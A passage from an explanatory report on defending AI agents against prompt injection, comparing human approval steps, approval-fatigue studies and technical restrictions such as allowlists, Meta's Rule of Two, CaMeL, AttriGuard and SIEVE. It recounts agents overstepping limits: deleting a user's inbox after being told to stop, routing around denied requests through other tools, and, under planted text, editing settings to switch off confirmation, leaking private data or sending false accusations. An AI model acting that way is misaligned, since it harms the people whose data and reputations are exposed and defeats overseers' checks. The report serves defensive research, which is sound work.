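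Approval matters more where liability depends on fault, as it usually does in American defamation law. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it can make mistakes, and it found no negligence by OpenAI. An email in an owner's name carries no such warning, and an owner who approved it can hardly deny having had a chance to read it. Neither case involved an agent that a stranger had tricked, so neither shows how a court would divide the blame among the attacker, the owner and the company that made the agent.

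An approval step can also put responsibility on the wrong person. An employee who must clear a message every 15 seconds signs off on 240 an hour, including many they barely read. The manager who set that pace is then more responsible than the employee.

### Holding the exact message

An owner can tell an agent to ask before it sends anything, but the model may not follow that instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. An instruction to ask also shares the context window with any text written by strangers. In OpenAI's simulated workplace, such instructions prevented only about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised messages.

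A sound approval step works outside the model. When the model writes a call to send an email, the surrounding software stores the call instead of running it. The software then shows the reviewer the recipients, the full text and the attachments, all copied from the stored call. If the reviewer accepts, the software sends exactly that version. If the agent later changes anything, even one address, the software has to request approval again. GitHub's separate posting job, which let the GitLost comment through, also holds proposed messages outside the agent, but no person reviews them.

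The software must not rely on the agent's description of the message, because attackers can make approval requests misleading. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval screen that takes its facts from a recorder the agent cannot alter. They cite work by Yang Wang on "approval laundering", in which the software runs a different action from the one the user approved.

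The approval request should also go to an account that only the real owner can log in to. Shapira gave Ash its orders while posing as Chris, so if Ash's software had asked for approval in the same chat, she could have approved her own false accusation.

The approval requirement has to cover every tool that can send information to outsiders, because an agent may find a way around a single rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, notes that agents look for another route after a user denies a request. For example, an agent that cannot send an email might post the same text through a browser.

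Even an exact copy of the message can leave out what the reviewer needs to know. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is allowed and the file name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's rule only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

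Their screen therefore shows the user's original restriction word for word. Below it, the screen shows the pending action and one sentence on where the attachment came from, with links to the recorded events that support it. The user still has to judge whether the action violates the restriction. Showing where information came from could also help reviewers catch false statements. A reviewer who learns that an accusation came from a stranger's email an hour ago has a reason to doubt it beyond anything in the accusation itself.

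### What companies ask users to confirm

Chaikin and Sahib take the strictest position, arguing that a browser should always ask the user to confirm right before it sends an email, whatever the user approved earlier in the task. A user who accepts a plan to "deal with the inbox" would still have to confirm each email.

OpenAI described a looser rule for its Atlas browser in December 2025. It said it designs its agents to ask before "certain consequential actions", such as making purchases or sending emails, and it urged users to check the action and the information the agent would share. The same announcement includes the demonstration in which the Atlas agent sent a resignation letter the user had not requested. OpenAI does not explain why the confirmation requirement did not prevent this.

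Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, the user had to approve every action that fell under a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way for users to set permissions. Claude, Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex asked the user for approval at least some of the time. Michael and Roesner conclude that companies tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users cannot inspect or control.

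Anthropic has since moved its products towards the automated reviewer. In Claude Code's "auto mode", as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic made this the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. What happens before a message goes out now depends on the product and the mode:

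| Product or proposal | What happens before a message goes out |
|---|---|
| Chaikin and Sahib's rule for browsers | The user confirms every email |
| ChatGPT Atlas, December 2025 | OpenAI intends the agent to ask about emails and some other actions |
| Claude with Gmail, outside auto mode | The user approves each email, unless their organisation lets members skip this |
| Claude in Chrome, automatic approval | A separate check compares the message with the user's request and blocks a mismatch |
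| Claude in Chrome, all approvals skipped | The message goes out unchecked |

Anthropic's default is an automated check, but its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to stay close, or to consider approving actions themselves, when the work involves money, important files or "messages sent as you". An organisation's administrators can mark an action such as sending email as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, and individual users cannot override that choice.

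### How often people catch a bad action

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code because it had concluded that users were hardly reviewing what they approved. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). High approval rates don't prove carelessness, since most of these commands were harmless and a perfect reviewer would have approved them too. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they do say no when a question seems to call for a decision.

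Many users also choose not to be asked for approval. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner observed in 2025 that people select "Always Allow" and stop monitoring their agents. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned permission checks off at some point or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

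*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the actions went through on automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time.

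To test reviewers directly, Anthropic then paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

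Anthropic was defending a decision to stop asking users for approval. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the projects' owners would. A shell command is also harder to read than an email. But the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing testers with other testers under the same conditions, so it is fairly good evidence that long runs of prompts wear people down.

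Yan's study comes closer to everyday messages. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time. Of the 96 they let through, 30 were the same phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%. The action they blocked most often was a public post saying that the user was travelling, which seven of the 34 still allowed.

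Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of the prompt matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's stated rules.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions that people approved | Legitimate actions that people approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, recipient and file | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
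| Those details, the user's rule and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing people more information helped a good deal. Organising the same facts better may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, the last two rows could differ by chance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people using either of the fuller screens let through seven of 30. People shown the short description took half as long as those shown the consequence screen, but let through more than twice as many forbidden actions.

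Two other studies looked at people who used an agent's work but weren't asked to approve each action. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with hijacked agents, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of those whose sole warning was a notice at the start had noticed a problem, compared with 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60, which makes the comparison less reliable.

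The alert worked far better when checking was easy. It raised detection from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task, where the agent replied with private information and then deleted the evidence. The email result is weak evidence against approval steps, because the alert required only an acknowledgement, whereas an approval step would have shown the reply before it was sent. More worryingly, many people who saw warnings and still missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign of a careful product.

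In the other study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers resolved the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. A reviewer who feels sure may therefore have stopped early.

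Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how common the bad actions were. They made up half of Hossain and colleagues' cases and seven of Yan's 18, but Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. They would be rarer still in an ordinary mailbox, and a reviewer who has approved 500 harmless emails has little reason to expect a fraud in the next one. Rates of 60% or 75% are therefore likely to overstate how well an approval step works in daily use. However, an owner reading an email about their own affairs has knowledge that no study participant had. Dana would know at once that she had not asked anyone to forward the supplier's invoice.

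### What reviewing 20,000 messages costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents write 20,000 messages in a month, 20 of which are bad, and that reviewing each message takes 15 seconds. Reviewing them all takes about 83 hours. If reviewers catch 70% of the bad messages, they stop 14 and let 6 through.

Now suppose software ranks the messages by risk and sends only the riskiest 5% to reviewers, who take about 4 hours to check these 1,000 messages. If the 1,000 include 18 of the 20 bad ones and the reviewers catch 80% of them, they stop 14.4 on average. The other 3.6 get through, along with the 2 that nobody reviewed, for a total of 5.6. That is slightly fewer than when reviewers check every message, and it takes a twentieth of the work.

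The comparison depends on the assumptions behind it:

| What changes | Reviewing everything | Reviewing the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 hours, 6 get through | 4 hours, 5.6 get through |
| Reviewers catch 70% in both cases | 83 hours, 6 get through | 4 hours, 7.4 get through |
| The ranking finds only 12 of the 20 | 83 hours, 6 get through | 4 hours, 10.4 get through |
| Tired reviewers of the full set catch 13.6% | 83 hours, 17.3 get through | 4 hours, 5.6 get through |
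| Hossain and colleagues' short prompt for everything, their consequence screen for the riskiest | 91 hours, 11 get through | 9 hours, 6.4 get through |

Selective review depends most on the ranking. If its reviewers catch 80% of the bad messages they see, the ranking has to flag at least 17.5 of the 20 bad messages for selective review to match full review. An attacker can try to get a planted message past the ranking by making it look routine, as with the GitLost issue.

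The assumed rise from 70% to 80% also matters, but the evidence for it is too mixed to rely on. A reviewer of the smaller set would see a bad message about once in 56 instead of once in 1,000, which ought to help. The fatigue of Anthropic's testers suggests that fewer prompts help too. But Yan also tested selective review, using a model that passed 10 of the 18 actions to the user, including all seven that went too far. Those participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the people who had to approve everything. The difference is small enough to be chance, and a day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to set in.

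If reviewers catch 70% either way, full review takes 79 more hours and stops 1.4 more bad messages, or about 57 hours for each extra message stopped. That time would not be worth spending to stop a clumsy thank-you note, but it might be to stop a false accusation sent to every customer. Counting messages treats the two as equal, so a company should rank messages by how much harm they could do as well as by how suspicious they look.

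The example leaves out legitimate messages that reviewers wrongly stop. Volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen refused about 14% of legitimate actions. At that rate, full review would block about 2,800 legitimate messages and selective review about 140. Reviewers who rarely see a bad message would presumably refuse fewer legitimate ones, but they would probably also miss more bad ones.

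Who does the reviewing also matters. If 1,000 people each send 20 of the 20,000 messages, reviewing everything takes each person five minutes a month, and every reviewer knows what their messages are about. If a few employees must read a support chatbot's entire output, the 83 hours become a serious burden. Chaikin and Sahib's rule is therefore reasonable for a personal assistant but hard to apply to a call centre.

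### Approving less and holding more

Approval fatigue is a strong objection to asking a person about every action, but a much weaker one to asking only about what leaves the owner's control, because most of an agent's steps are reading, searching or editing that no outsider sees. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his coding. When Claude reviews another team's work on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out. A company could build the same check into its software by holding messages to outsiders for approval by default.

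An automated reviewer can further narrow what a person has to decide. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. The prompt was worth reading because a specific action had triggered it.

Automated reviewers miss things that an attentive owner would catch. In March, the reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. It usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the text that the agent has read, which keeps planted instructions from influencing it. This also means it could not detect that the false closing notice in the museum's digest came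 from a visitor. The museum had asked for a digest, so the call to publish one would look proper. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high.

Approval also causes delay, especially when an agent works overnight and nobody is awake to approve its actions. According to Anthropic, teams and businesses that adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although they may already have been faster than other teams. Two of its customers, Adobe and the self-driving car company Nuro, let agents run unattended and have engineers review only the finished pull requests. An agent that answers email could similarly draft replies overnight for its owner to check in the morning.

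The simplest way to require approval is to have the agent write only drafts. The owner opens each draft in their own mail program, sees the real recipients, edits the message if necessary and sends it, becoming its author in the ordinary sense. But drafts do not ensure that anyone reads the whole message, and the experimental worm Morris II relied on drafts to spread. Drafts also do not help a business that wants its chatbot to answer customers immediately.

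Delayed sending suits work that can wait a short time but not until a person approves it. The software shows the owner what is about to go out, holds it for perhaps an hour, and sends it unless someone objects. A one-time login code like the one in the Comet demonstration would probably expire before the message was sent. The delay also gives a company time to notice that 100 of its agents are about to send the same warning, which would slow a self-copying message. But a lack of objections is weak evidence that anyone has read the message, so a delay does much less than approval to make a person answerable for it.

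None of these arrangements stops an owner from approving a falsehood. Some owners would want the lie sent. Owners who believe it are harder to guard against, because they can judge a message only by what they know. The museum's director can see that a closing notice is false, but an owner who reads that a stranger has been threatening people may have no way to check, and may approve the warning out of concern. Showing where the claim came from would help some of these owners, and requiring a second person's approval for any message that accuses someone by name would help a few more. The person accused would still have no part in the decision, so approval protects other people from false messages much less than it protects owners from their agents.

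## Restrictions that work without a reviewer

Reviewers get tired, and an owner who believes a false accusation may well approve sending it. Some limits do not depend on anyone reading the message. If Dana's agent has no way to send anything, the stranger's paragraph cannot make it send the invoice, whatever the model outputs and however often the stranger tries. But this limit also blocks useful messages, and every restriction reduces the work the agent can do for its owner.

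### Fewer ways to send

| Restriction | Harm it stops | Harm it leaves | Useful work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sending tool | Every message, post and upload | False statements in what the agent tells its owner | Replies, bookings and any other contact with people |
| Drafts only | Messages that go out while nobody is looking | Anything the owner sends without reading | Immediate answers |
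| Allowlist of recipients or destinations | Leaks to strangers | Falsehoods and self-copying messages sent to people on the list | First contact with anyone new |
| Sending limit | Mass mailings | A single damaging message | Newsletters, and replies on busy days |
| Separate accounts for reading and posting | Theft of anything the reading account cannot open | Planted text that passes from the reading agent to the posting agent | Tasks that need both accounts at once |

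A ban on sending, like an approval step, has to cover every tool that can reach outsiders. An agent that can only open web pages can still put private data into a web address and open it, which sends the data to whoever runs the site. Meta suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, points out that a connector that can only read today may be able to write after an update, and advises keeping the new action switched off until someone has reviewed it.

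Draft-only access still needs a person to press send, but nothing goes out if that person does nothing. Some drafts are public, though. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a coding agent that may open a draft pull request in a private repository but may not merge it. On a public repository, anyone can read a draft pull request, so the same permission would protect the project's code but would not have kept the demonstration user's salary out of the Pacman project.

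An allowlist would have kept Dana's invoice from the stranger. The list has to be narrow, because one that allowed all of Reddit would have let Comet post the login code. Even a narrow list does little to stop false statements or self-copying messages. Ash sent its accusation to its own contacts, who would be on an allowlist, and self-copying messages also travel between people who already write to each other. An allowlist would also seriously hamper Dana's practice, because new clients are strangers when they first get in touch.

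The agent must not be able to change the list. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, cite a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Planted text got the agent to edit a settings file so that the software stopped asking for confirmation. The agent then ran the attacker's command. Their system, Argus, runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system that every program must go through to open a file or a network connection, so an agent can't switch it off by editing its own settings. Argus blocked 74.1% of attacks on average across four models. It is less reliable than a fixed limit partly because it also has to determine which actions fit the user's task, and it can get this wrong.

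A sending limit should count recipients rather than messages, because one email can go to a whole mailing list. If Ash could have reached only ten people a day, the researchers who questioned its message within minutes would have had time to stop the rest. A daily limit slows an outbreak but doesn't end it. In the invented outbreak where each carrier writes to 50 contacts, a limit of ten a day would spread those messages over five days. A limit would not have helped Dana, because the stranger needed only one email.

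The Comet attack was possible because the assistant read a stranger's comment while logged in to the user's mail. Separate accounts address this problem. In *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts, Willison (2025) welcomes the "logged out mode" in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which lets the agent act on websites without the user's logins. A company can go further by having one agent read a forum and another, which never opens the forum, post in the company's name.

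The protection depends on what the reading agent passes to the posting agent. If it passes a paragraph of text, it may also pass the planted instruction. Willison describes a stricter design for finding a month's invoices and sending them to the accounts department, in which a separate agent reads each file and answers only yes or no. A planted file might be wrongly counted as an invoice, but a yes-or-no answer cannot include a new recipient. The design suits sorting and counting, but it doesn't work for tasks that need the files' text.

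### The Rule of Two and a public agent

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, tells developers which powers to keep apart. Within one session, meaning one context window, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

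A person or some other reliable check has to supervise any agent that needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally in the same session. Meta describes three ways to keep an email assistant from freely combining these capabilities. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes untrusted input. It could work in a test environment with no real data, which removes access to private data. Or it could send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft, which limits external communication. An agent may also switch capabilities partway through, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

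The rule would have flagged GitLost, where the agent read strangers' issues, could open a private repository and replied in public. But suppose the museum runs a second agent to answer questions on a public forum. It reads posts by anyone (A) and replies under the museum's name (C), but it can open only the museum's public website, so it lacks B and complies with the rule. A visitor could still plant an instruction in a question about parking and make the agent falsely announce that the museum will close next month.

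Willison's objection to the rule covers this case. He reports that Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B was meant to write only to systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label on each permitted pair from "safe" to "lower risk".

On that reading, the museum's forum account might count as a sensitive system, because people act on what it posts. The agent would then have all three properties and need supervision, as would almost any agent that writes in public for an organisation. But Meta's example of an acceptable agent with A and C is a research assistant that reads untrusted pages and fills in forms on any website, as long as its browser holds no private data. Meta also lists misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence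 outcomes" that the rule does not cover. A developer who followed the published rule would probably release the museum's agent. Ayzenberg's test was harm to the agent's user, but a false notice mainly harms the visitors who cancel their trips.

### One repository per session

Unlike the Rule of Two, which limits what an agent is able to do, a data-flow rule limits where information can go while the agent works. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner published one alongside their attack on the GitHub connector. Software compares the repository named in each of the agent's calls with those named earlier in the session, and blocks the call if the repository or its owner differs.

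In the Pacman attack, the agent first listed the issues in the public game's repository. Under a rule that limits each session to one repository, that call would have restricted the session to the public repository. The rule would then have stopped the agent from opening a private repository, so the salary would never have entered the context window. The software doesn't have to recognise the planted issue as an attack to enforce this rule. The same rule would have stopped the agent in GitLost from opening the private README.

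The rule blocks any job that involves two projects, such as copying a licence file or tracing a bug into a shared library, even when both repositories are public and nothing could leak. It also covers only the tools on its list, and it resets with each new session. An agent confined to the Pacman game's repository could still publish a stranger's false statement about the game's author, because the issue that makes the statement and the pull request that repeats it belong to the same repository.

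### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A rule that covers whole repositories is crude because it treats all their contents alike. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

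1. A "privileged" model reads the request and the tool descriptions but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder to it.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and stores it. The privileged model never reads the text.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an email address and nothing else.
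4. The interpreter labels the address with its origin. Since it came from an email, the label marks it as untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the label against a policy. If the address is one the user trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the software can ask the user.

An instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the instruction has no tools. The planted text might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. DeepMind's researchers pointed out that Willison's 2023 design, which had the two models but no labels, would then have sent the message to the wrong person. Labels also record who may read each piece of data, so a policy can stop a private file from going to an outsider.

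In a test by He and colleagues on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, compared with about 16% of attacks on undefended agents. CaMeL's protection was expensive in completed tasks:

| Who tested it | Comparison | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without and with CaMeL | 57.6% fell to 38.0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, without and with CaMeL | 59.8% fell to 37.0% |
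| Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus* | CaMeL on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo's banking tasks, without and with its policy checks | 66.7% fell to 37.5% |
| Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench, without and with CaMeL, no policies | 13.4 percentage points fewer |

CaMeL is also slow. With Gemini, an average task took 165 seconds instead of 11.

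CaMeL lowers an agent's performance in two ways. First, the model must write its program before it sees the data, so it needs to know what form each tool's results will take. Stronger models handle this better. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies and measured an average loss of 21.6 points across five models, against 13.4 for the two strongest. Second, the policies forbid some legitimate tasks. Garby and colleagues found that turning the policies on cut the completed runs from 32 of 48 to 18. Those 48 runs repeat only 16 different tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

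Garby and colleagues also show what each part contributes. Of 144 combinations of banking task and attack, 97 required a step that the program for the owner's task would never contain. Fixing the plan defeats nearly all of these without any policy. The exception was a request to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In two runs the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which branch ran, and the attack succeeded.

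### Successors that complete more tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with its policies always on, twice as many as CaMeL. Randori's program can declare exceptions to these policies. For example, if the owner asks Randori to pay the bill described in a file, the program can mark the file's contents as acceptable for that payment, but only before anyone has read the file. When the researchers removed this ability, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

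Garby and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked proof that Randori's interpreter prevents a kind of leak that CaMeL can miss. When a secret decides whether a program changes a value, CaMeL labels the value only if the change happens, but an unchanged value can also reveal the secret. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task where the owner had told the agent to pay whatever a file said and the attacker had rewritten the file.

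CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent got details of job applicants from a database agent and passed a summary to a third agent to send to a colleague. The summary came with text planted in the database. The third agent treated the whole message as its owner's request, so its plan also included emailing the applicants' details to an outside address.

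The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter keeps anything a tool has returned out of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. With multi-CaMeL, the two strongest models' task completion rates on AssetOpsBench fell by less than one further percentage point. But no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the test provides little evidence of how much the newest models benefit.

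A looser separation interferes less with the agent's work. In AGENTSYS, by Wen and colleagues, temporary worker agents read the untrusted text and return only values in a form the main agent has specified. The main agent may look at those values and change its plan, which CaMeL forbids. AGENTSYS completed 64.36% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 63.54% for an undefended agent, and 0.78% of attacks succeeded. With only the separation and none of the system's extra checks, 2.19% succeeded.

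### Asking what caused the action

Another way to avoid a fixed plan is to let the agent work normally and check, before each tool call, whether the owner's request or the retrieved text caused it. AttriGuard (He et al.) does this by experiment. When the agent proposes a call, the software reruns the step with the same history, except that another model has rewritten the retrieved text to sound less like a command. For example, an order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text mentions sending one.

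If the agent proposes the same call again, the software runs it. If the agent doesn't, the software blocks the call and warns the agent of a possible injection. If the agent proposes the call with different details, another model judges whether it still fits the owner's request. Dana's agent would probably still try to fetch her mail however dull the emails were, but it would have much less reason to send an invoice to a stranger.

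None of the standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark got past AttriGuard. Compared with undefended agents, agents using it completed about 10 percentage points more tasks with Gemini and about 5 points fewer with Llama. They also took roughly three times as long. He et al. then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases with Gemini (6.6%) and six with Llama (9.8%). Against three other defences on Gemini, it succeeded in 30% to 82% of cases. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard.

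These results are good, but AttriGuard relies on models to rewrite text and compare calls, so it cannot rule out a harmful call the way removing the tool does. An attacker with 200 private attempts would still get through in about one case in 10 to 15.

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the details of each tool call to identify what caused it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the document contains both the real account number and a planted demand for a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool and draw on the same source. Before the agent reads anything, SIEVE lists the calls expected from the request and where each detail should come from, such as an amount the user stated or a particular field in an earlier result. Calls that match go ahead. A model scores the rest, and the software approves them, blocks them or asks the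 user.

With SIEVE, 0.34% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed 87.63% of its ordinary tasks. On AgentLure, a benchmark whose attacks are disguised as evidence relevant to the task, 5.94% succeeded. SIEVE still relies partly on a reviewer, because it asks the user questions. In the tests, a program that knew what the user would know answered them, but people in Hossain and colleagues' study approved many actions that broke their own rules.

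### When only the content is false

None of these restrictions would stop a planted comment from changing the museum's digest. The agent needs a publishing tool, the museum's own website is the right destination, and one post a week is within any sensible limit. The comments are public, so nothing private can leak. Under CaMeL, the program would fetch the comments, have the quarantined model summarise them and publish the summary. A planted comment cannot add a step to the program, but it can change the summary. The label would correctly mark the digest as coming from untrusted comments, but the museum would have to allow digests with that label to be published, because every digest comes from those comments.

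AttriGuard might catch a comment that orders the agent to add a closing notice, because rewriting the comment takes away the order's force. But if a comment only states that "the museum is closed all of next month", the call would pass, because the rewriting is designed to preserve facts and the claim would appear in both runs. He et al. exclude tasks where the owner lets untrusted text settle the decision, and attacks that only change what an agent writes to its user. They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases for these reasons, so AttriGuard's perfect score does not cover those cases.

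Garby and colleagues call cases like the rewritten payment file the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences, and note that four independently built systems ran into the same few cases. In one, an agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, including a planted one. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the attacker's words appeared in the answer. The researchers treat it as a quirk of the scoring, which is reasonable when a user has asked to see reviews. The same quotation would be harmful if the agent were publishing the reviews under a hotel's name.

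None of these defences checks whether a statement is true, but some of their parts could help. The simplest approach is to use the source labels to attribute claims in the published text. If a sentence is labelled as coming from a comment, the software could require the digest to say so, as in "One visitor wrote that the museum will close." The statement is then accurate, and readers can judge how much to trust a stranger's remark. The digest would be clumsier, and some readers would still believe the visitor.

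The museum could also restrict the form of the content by having the quarantined model return only counts, such as 40 comments about the café and 12 about the queues. A planted comment could then change a count by one but could not insert an announcement. However, the digest would lose visitors' own words, which may be the reason the museum wanted one.

Software can require some facts to come from a particular source. SIEVE already ties a payment to a named field, and the museum could similarly tie opening dates to its own calendar. The software would block publication if any date in the digest disagreed with the calendar. This would catch the false closing notice without a reviewer, provided the software recognised the sentence as a statement about opening dates. A second model could identify such statements, but it would have to read the planted text and might be fooled by it.

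An accusation is harder to check because there is no equivalent of a calendar to check it against. Requiring two sources would help only if they were independent, and on Moltbook one person apparently ran four accounts that wrote a third of the comments Li collected. An owner could forbid the agent to publish any allegation about a named person that rests on unverified text. This rule would have stopped Ash's email if the software had treated an unverified chat account as an untrusted source. It would also have stopped Doug's warning to Mira, which was useful and largely true.
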